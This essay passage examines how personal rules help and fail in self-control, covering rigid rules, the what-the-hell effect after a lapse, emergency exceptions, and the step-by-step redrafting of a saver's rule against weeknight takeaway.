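The saver's rule against weeknight takeaway stops her from ordering soup when she has flu, but lets her spend $40 in a restaurant the same evening. Any rule simple enough to follow will forbid some good choices and permit some bad ones. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998), a paper on strategies for avoiding case-by-case decisions, treats both kinds of mistake as a normal drawback of rules.

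### Rules that don't fit

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think sensible people try to keep down the combined burden of effort spent deciding and harm from mistakes. Someone with good judgement makes fewer mistakes by judging each case on its merits, but has to make the effort every time. A rule moves most of that effort to the start. It suits people who expect many similar choices and know enough about them to write a decent rule.

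Suppose the saver spends two hours adding up her orders and drafting her rule, and that arguing with herself would otherwise take ten minutes each weeknight. If the rule ends the argument, she gets her two hours back after twelve weeknights. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that if she keeps reopening the argument, she has done the work of making the rule and still has all the work of deciding.

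The best reply to the complaint that a strict rule fits some cases badly is that the rule doesn't have to match perfect judgement, only improve on the case-by-case choosing that led to three orders a week.

A strict rule won't always do harm. Suppose an investor backs only seed-stage companies, and without this rule would put $100,000 into each of ten later-stage companies. If one returned $600,000 and the others $20,000 each, she would get back $780,000 of her $1 million, so the rule would save her $220,000, even if she heard for years about the winner she turned down. But if the winner returned $1.2 million, she would get back $1.38 million, and the rule would cost her $380,000. The result depends on one company, and she can't learn how good it was from the deals she accepts. She could list the outside deals that tempted her and check a few years later how they did. She could also write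 a small allowance into the rule, perhaps 5% of her money, to find out with less money at risk whether she is good at later-stage deals.

Some rules work badly because they measure the wrong thing, like the daily earnings target of Bénabou and Tirole's cab driver. Say the target is $200. On a busy day, at $40 an hour, the driver goes home after five hours. On a slow day, at $20 an hour, he stays out for ten. He earns $400 in fifteen hours, but he would have earned $450 by driving seven and a half hours each day. The target does stop him from going home whenever he feels tired, but a rule about hours would do the same and be just as easy to check.

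### Giving up after one lapse

People who break a rule once sometimes abandon restraint altogether, which psychologists call the what-the-hell effect. The saver orders noodles on Monday, decides the week is ruined, and orders again on Tuesday, when she would otherwise have cooked.

The research began with dieters. In 1975, Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave people no milkshake, one or two, and then had them taste ice cream. *Herman and Polivy's Restrained Eating Model* (Lowe, 2017) reports that restrained eaters, who chronically try to limit what they eat, ate about 66% more ice cream after a milkshake than without one, while other people ate about 47% less.

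Dieters may overeat because they believe they have broken their diet. PsyBlog's *The What-The-Hell Effect* describes a later experiment in which everyone ate the same size slice of pizza, but the experimenters made it look larger to some people. Dieters who thought they had gone over their limit then ate over 50% more cookies than non-dieters. Dieters who thought they were within their limit ate about the same amount as non-dieters.

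Duke cites work on the effect by the psychologists Cochran and Tesser (1996). A blog run by EFPSA, a European federation of psychology students' associations, credits them with distinguishing goals of cutting something down from goals of building something up. The blog recommends that people who are cutting down take a longer view. Someone trying to save $400 in a month may feel that failing to save $10 one day is a catastrophe, although they can still reach the monthly total.

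This makes a category decision seem unusually vulnerable to lapses. The saver's rule is to stop doing something, and she keeps or breaks it every evening. Because the rule is a bright line, she can't pretend that she hasn't crossed it. Bénabou and Tirole give an example of how people think about such lapses: "If I eat this tempting dessert, there goes my whole diet." This belief gives someone a good reason to refuse dessert, but also a good reason to give up on the diet after eating it.

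The collapse is harder to find outside the laboratory, though. In *Consumption After a Diet Violation*, Tomiyama, Moskovich and colleagues (2009) paged female students about once an hour for two days to ask whether they had eaten and whether they had broken their usual diet. The 118 women in the analysis reported 567 violations. A violation made no detectable difference to whether they ate during the next hour, even among the most restrained eaters.

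In a second study, 50 women who were already recording their food drank a milkshake on the seventh day, for what they thought was a separate experiment. They recorded an average of 1,410 kilocalories that day, compared with 1,497 on other days. Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the women made up for the milkshake by eating less afterwards. However, the lowest total for that day was 19 kilocalories, far less than a milkshake contains, so at least one woman apparently left it out. If many did, they ate as usual rather than less, but there was no sign of a binge in either case.

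These women weren't especially strict, averaging 6.6 on a restraint scale that goes up to 17. They also drank the milkshake because an experimenter asked them to, so they could learn little about their willpower from it. Herman and Mack's study had the same weakness, but the first of the two newer studies didn't, because it counted ordinary lapses. Tomiyama and colleagues suspect that the older experiments made restraint unusually difficult by having people taste several flavours of ice cream straight after the milkshake, with plenty left in front of them. If they're right, it would help to get away from the temptation after a lapse, so the saver could close the app before she looks at desserts.

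Duke counts the what-the-hell effect as a form of tilt, so her advice to plan for setbacks applies here too. The plan can include further precommitments and criteria for changing course, and she expects having one to make the setback less upsetting. This seems sensible even if the effect is weaker than the early experiments suggested, because planning takes almost no effort. The saver should word the plan carefully, since "If I slip, I'll start again next Monday" excuses more slips for the rest of the week.

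### Keeping a rule too well

Ainslie considers personal rules the most powerful defence against hyperbolic discounting, but also the one most likely to damage a person's long-term interests. One side effect he describes is legalism, where people follow a rule's wording but lose sight of its purpose. The saver might walk to the restaurant and buy her noodles at the counter, reasoning that she hasn't "ordered" anything. People also hide their lapses from themselves. If one lapse threatens the whole rule, the saver has a motive not to notice it, and she may stop opening her bank statements.

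A person may also keep a strict rule when breaking it would be better. Bénabou and Tirole connect this excessive restraint with miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. In their model, it is more likely when people have little confidence in their willpower. Unfortunately, those people are probably the most attracted to strict rules.

They also cite an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in which people chose the prize they would get if they won a draw. About a quarter chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash worth at least as much. They could have bought the luxury with the cash, but some explained that they would have ended up spending it on something like rent. When the alternative to cash was credit towards groceries, 92% took the cash. Some people evidently want a commitment that makes them enjoy themselves.

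Rules about food need particular care. Lowe describes a theory from cognitive behavioural therapy that extreme and rigid dietary rules underlie the binges in bulimia nervosa. He thinks people have exaggerated the psychological dangers of dieting, and Tomiyama and colleagues mention an experiment in which a low-calorie diet reduced bulimic symptoms. Even so, anyone who has had an eating disorder would do well to talk to a clinician before adopting a food rule.

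### No exceptions, or a few?

One way to make a rule less rigid is to turn it into a presumption, which people follow unless something special comes up. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest a presumption against chocolate cake that could give way on special occasions, when the cake looks particularly good. A presumption seems too weak for Dr. Evil decisions, because the cake usually looks good enough to justify an exception.

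Allowing a fixed number of exceptions is more promising. On *Choiceology*, a Charles Schwab podcast, the marketing researcher Marissa Sharif described her work with Suzanne Shu on what they call emergency reserves. In one study, they randomly assigned people to reach a daily step target seven days a week, five days a week, or seven days a week with two emergency skip days. The group with skip days took more steps and hit the target more often than either other group. The podcast's host, Katy Milkman, put the gains over standard goals at 20% for steps and 40% for reaching the goal.

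The five-day goal and the goal with two skip days require the same amount of walking, so the difference between those groups must come from how people thought about the goal. Sharif's explanation is that people with skip days aim for all seven days and save the skips in case they need them more later. If they miss a day, they can use a skip and carry on, whereas someone with a strict seven-day goal who misses a day has failed for the week. She found that calling the skips "emergency" days helps because it makes people reluctant to use them, and she recommends having few. Milkman owed her 326-day streak on the language app Duolingo to the "freezes" it allows for missed days.

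Whether a rule should allow exceptions depends largely on how an exception affects the next temptation. Missing Tuesday's walk doesn't make Wednesday's much harder, but one cigarette may make the next much harder to refuse. Bénabou and Tirole quote Ainslie's observations that people with addictions report urges to backslide even after years of abstinence, and that minor disturbances can set off new episodes. A former smoker may therefore need a ban that covers even a single cigarette late at night. Where an exception mainly means spending a little money or missing a little exercise, as with the saver's noodles, a small allowance could help her keep going.

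### Redrafting the takeaway rule

The saver's first draft was "I don't order takeaway on weeknights". Her three orders came on Monday, Wednesday and Thursday, so she changes "weeknights" to "Monday to Thursday", which settles whether Friday counts. "Order" is too narrow, because she could still collect the food herself or pay for half of her flatmate's curry. "I don't pay for dinner" would rule out both, but it would also stop her eating out, which she rarely does midweek, and she doesn't want to miss her sister's birthday. She settles on "From Monday to Thursday, I don't buy takeaway, delivered or collected, or chip in for anyone else's." She keeps "I don't" because the goal is her own.

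Next she checks whether it would be obvious if she broke the rule. She asks her flatmate to apply it to awkward cases like a supermarket pizza or a hot sandwich from the station at seven in the evening. If they disagree, she needs to reword the rule. She decides that the sandwich breaks the rule and the supermarket pizza doesn't, since the pizza costs about as much as cooking.

Then she considers exceptions. She can't exempt working late, an empty fridge or a friend in trouble, because those were the reasons for all three of her orders. The frozen chilli will cover the first two, and there is enough for the friend. She allows herself a few emergency orders for events she can't foresee, and leaves "emergency" undefined so that she can't argue over what counts as one.

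She can work out how many emergency orders her goal of saving $3,000 a year allows. Each takeaway costs $20 more than eating at home, and without the rule she would order 156 a year. If she allows one emergency order a month, she avoids 144 takeaways and saves $2,880, which is $120 too little. If she allows one every two months, she avoids 150 and saves exactly $3,000, so she chooses that. She has to mark each one on the calendar before she orders, so that she can't declare an emergency afterwards, and unused orders expire so that she can't save them up.

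She also decides that if she breaks the rule, she'll write down the date and the price, delete her card details from the app again, and apply the rule the next evening. She'll count all the evenings she has kept the rule, out of about 208 in the year, instead of her current run, because one lapse after sixty good evenings would cut the run to zero but leave the total at sixty. PsyBlog similarly recommends replacing a goal of avoiding something with a goal of accumulating something, as members of Alcoholics Anonymous do when they think about how many days they've been sober.

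For the review, the saver can use the "kill criteria" Duke recommends in her later book *Quit* (2022), which are conditions for stopping that a person sets in advance. The Investor's Podcast's *Betting Better in Markets & Life* (2022) presents them as a way to decide when to sell an investment, which people do especially badly while they are losing money. The saver is in a similar position at nine o'clock on a Monday, when she is hungry and suddenly doubts the whole idea. She therefore sets the review for the last Sunday in March, when she should have saved about $750. Any change will take effect a week later, so she can't repeal the rule at the moment she wants to order food.

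The finished rule reads:

> From Monday to Thursday, I don't buy takeaway, whether delivered or collected, or chip in for anyone else's. I can place one emergency order every two months, which I mark on the calendar before ordering. If I break the rule, I write it down, and the rule applies again the next evening. I review the rule on the last Sunday in March, and any changes start a week later.

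The saver's kill criteria should separate a rule she can't keep from a rule that doesn't work. If she has broken it more than four times by the review, she should replace the purely soft version with one that has some outside enforcement. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit mention a dieting teenager who lets an older sibling decide about dessert. Similarly, her flatmate could hold the password to the delivery app. If she has kept the rule but saved only $300, the money is being spent elsewhere, perhaps on Friday takeaways or expensive lunches. A stricter ban on weeknight noodles won't fix that, so she should play the Dr. Evil game again.

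Some signs of trouble should bring the review forward to the next Sunday:

- She often debates whether something counts as takeaway. The boundary is unclear, or she is looking for a way round it.
- She uses each emergency order in the first week it becomes available. She is treating it as a treat, and might do better with none.
- She has stopped recording lapses, although the delivery charges still appear on her bank statement.
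- One lapse regularly leads to another the next evening. She needs a better plan for the hour after she breaks the rule.
- She goes to bed hungry, or avoids seeing friends, to keep her record intact. She wanted $3,000, and she can save it without missing dinner.
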